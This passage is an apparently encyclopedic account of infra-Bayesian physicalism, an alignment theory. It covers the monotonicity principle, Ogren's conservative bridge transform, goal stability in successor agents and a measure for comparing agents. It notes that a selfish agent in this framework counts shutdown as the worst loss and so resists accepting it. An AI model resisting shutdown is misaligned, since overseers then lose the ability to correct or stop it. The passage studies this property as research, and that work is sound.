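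An agent that cares only about its own experiences would count death as the worst outcome. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, a life cut short gets the loss of its worst possible continuation. If the planner's life could have ended with a loss of 2 or 8, switching it off halfway counts as 8. If a second copy survives and ends with a loss of 2, the total loss is 2, because only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept a shutdown. Shifting the scale of the loss could help with AIXI but would not help here, because the result depends on how outcomes are ranked, and a shift leaves the ranking unchanged. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much suffering that world contains.

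People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle seems to exclude human values. Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since their ancestors had no need to be. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, that people who prefer death to some lives may be leaving room for an afterlife, or that one should simply accept the principle. They expected an AI that adopted its user's values in monotonic form to do limited damage, because it would go wrong mainly when its only options were destroying everything or something worse. In a review a year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

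### An attempt to remove the constraint

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) replaces the bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the possibilities in which the world runs as little as the hypothesis permits. If the vans follow A and go north, only α = {NN, NS} remains, so the world runs A but not B. The planner can now value avoiding W, because if a replacement drives safely, W does not run and the loss stays at 0.2.

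Ogren proves that the result always satisfies a basic condition on beliefs about computation, namely that the agent cannot be sure of a program's output unless the world runs that program. He also proves that applying the transform again to such a belief changes nothing. The monotonicity constraint disappears, and Kosoy later added a note to the 2021 article accepting that there seem to be ways to avoid it.

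However, the 2021 article had already considered keeping only these extreme possibilities, as a "cheap" way out, and had identified a drawback. Suppose engineers discover that each van's computer also works out B's output and stores it. Under the original transform, the planner had left open whether the world ran B, so this detail only narrows its beliefs. Under the conservative transform, it had been certain that the world did not run B, so it now has to reverse that belief. Kosoy and Appel expected such reversals to interfere with learning. The reversals may be manageable, since a planner whose prior includes the more detailed description as a separate hypothesis could shift its weight to that one. Ogren's definition therefore answers the objection about values, but a regret bound is needed to show that an agent using it can still learn well.

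An agent that can disvalue a computation has to be careful about what it simulates. A planner that tests B by simulating every detail of an accident makes the world run W. Ogren suggests that such an agent would use rougher methods to narrow down the possible results without running the full computation. For a metacognitive agent, this is a further exception to the assumption that running programs does no harm, and it applies even if the computer works perfectly.

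### What the theory adds to stability

An agent and its successor can now have exactly the same goal even if their sensors and actions differ, because both define their loss on the same pairs (y, α). But copying a loss function word for word can still change the goal. Kosoy and Appel distinguish an agent that maximises its own happiness, whose loss refers to its own code, from one that maximises Alice's. If the first agent copies its loss function into a successor with different code, "my own happiness" then means the successor's happiness.

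They also propose a measure for comparing agents by their code. Draw policies at random from some baseline distribution ξ, and ask how often one does at least as well as the policy G\* that the code G actually carries out:

$$g(G)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)\le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G^*)\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10, using base-2 logarithms. A planner could in principle use g to rate candidate replacements. Kosoy and Appel expected g to have no upper limit but had not proved it.

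Some of the proved results concern the behaviour of the bridge transform on finite sets. Another is that, when there really is a boundary between agent and environment, a selfish physicalist agent evaluates its policies just as an ordinary agent would. If the agent has a computer, this result requires that the programs run on it do not depend on what the agent does. A planner that tests an exact copy of itself violates this condition, and on the physicalist view the planner should expect to experience the test.

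The article contains no regret bound. Kosoy and Appel suggest that low regret should be possible if an experiment can reveal the true hypothesis with little loss. For the planner, the experiment would have to take place before midnight and show what happens afterwards. In her review a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems because she had mostly been working on bandits.

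The article also does not prove that a physicalist agent would keep its loss function when it could replace itself. The earlier proof for agents that rewrite their goals proceeds step by step along a single history of actions and observations, but here the agent's history can end while the things it values continue. A usable version would need a shortcut for computing the bridge transform, because even a few dozen programs give an unmanageable number of computational universes, and α can be any non-empty set of those universes.
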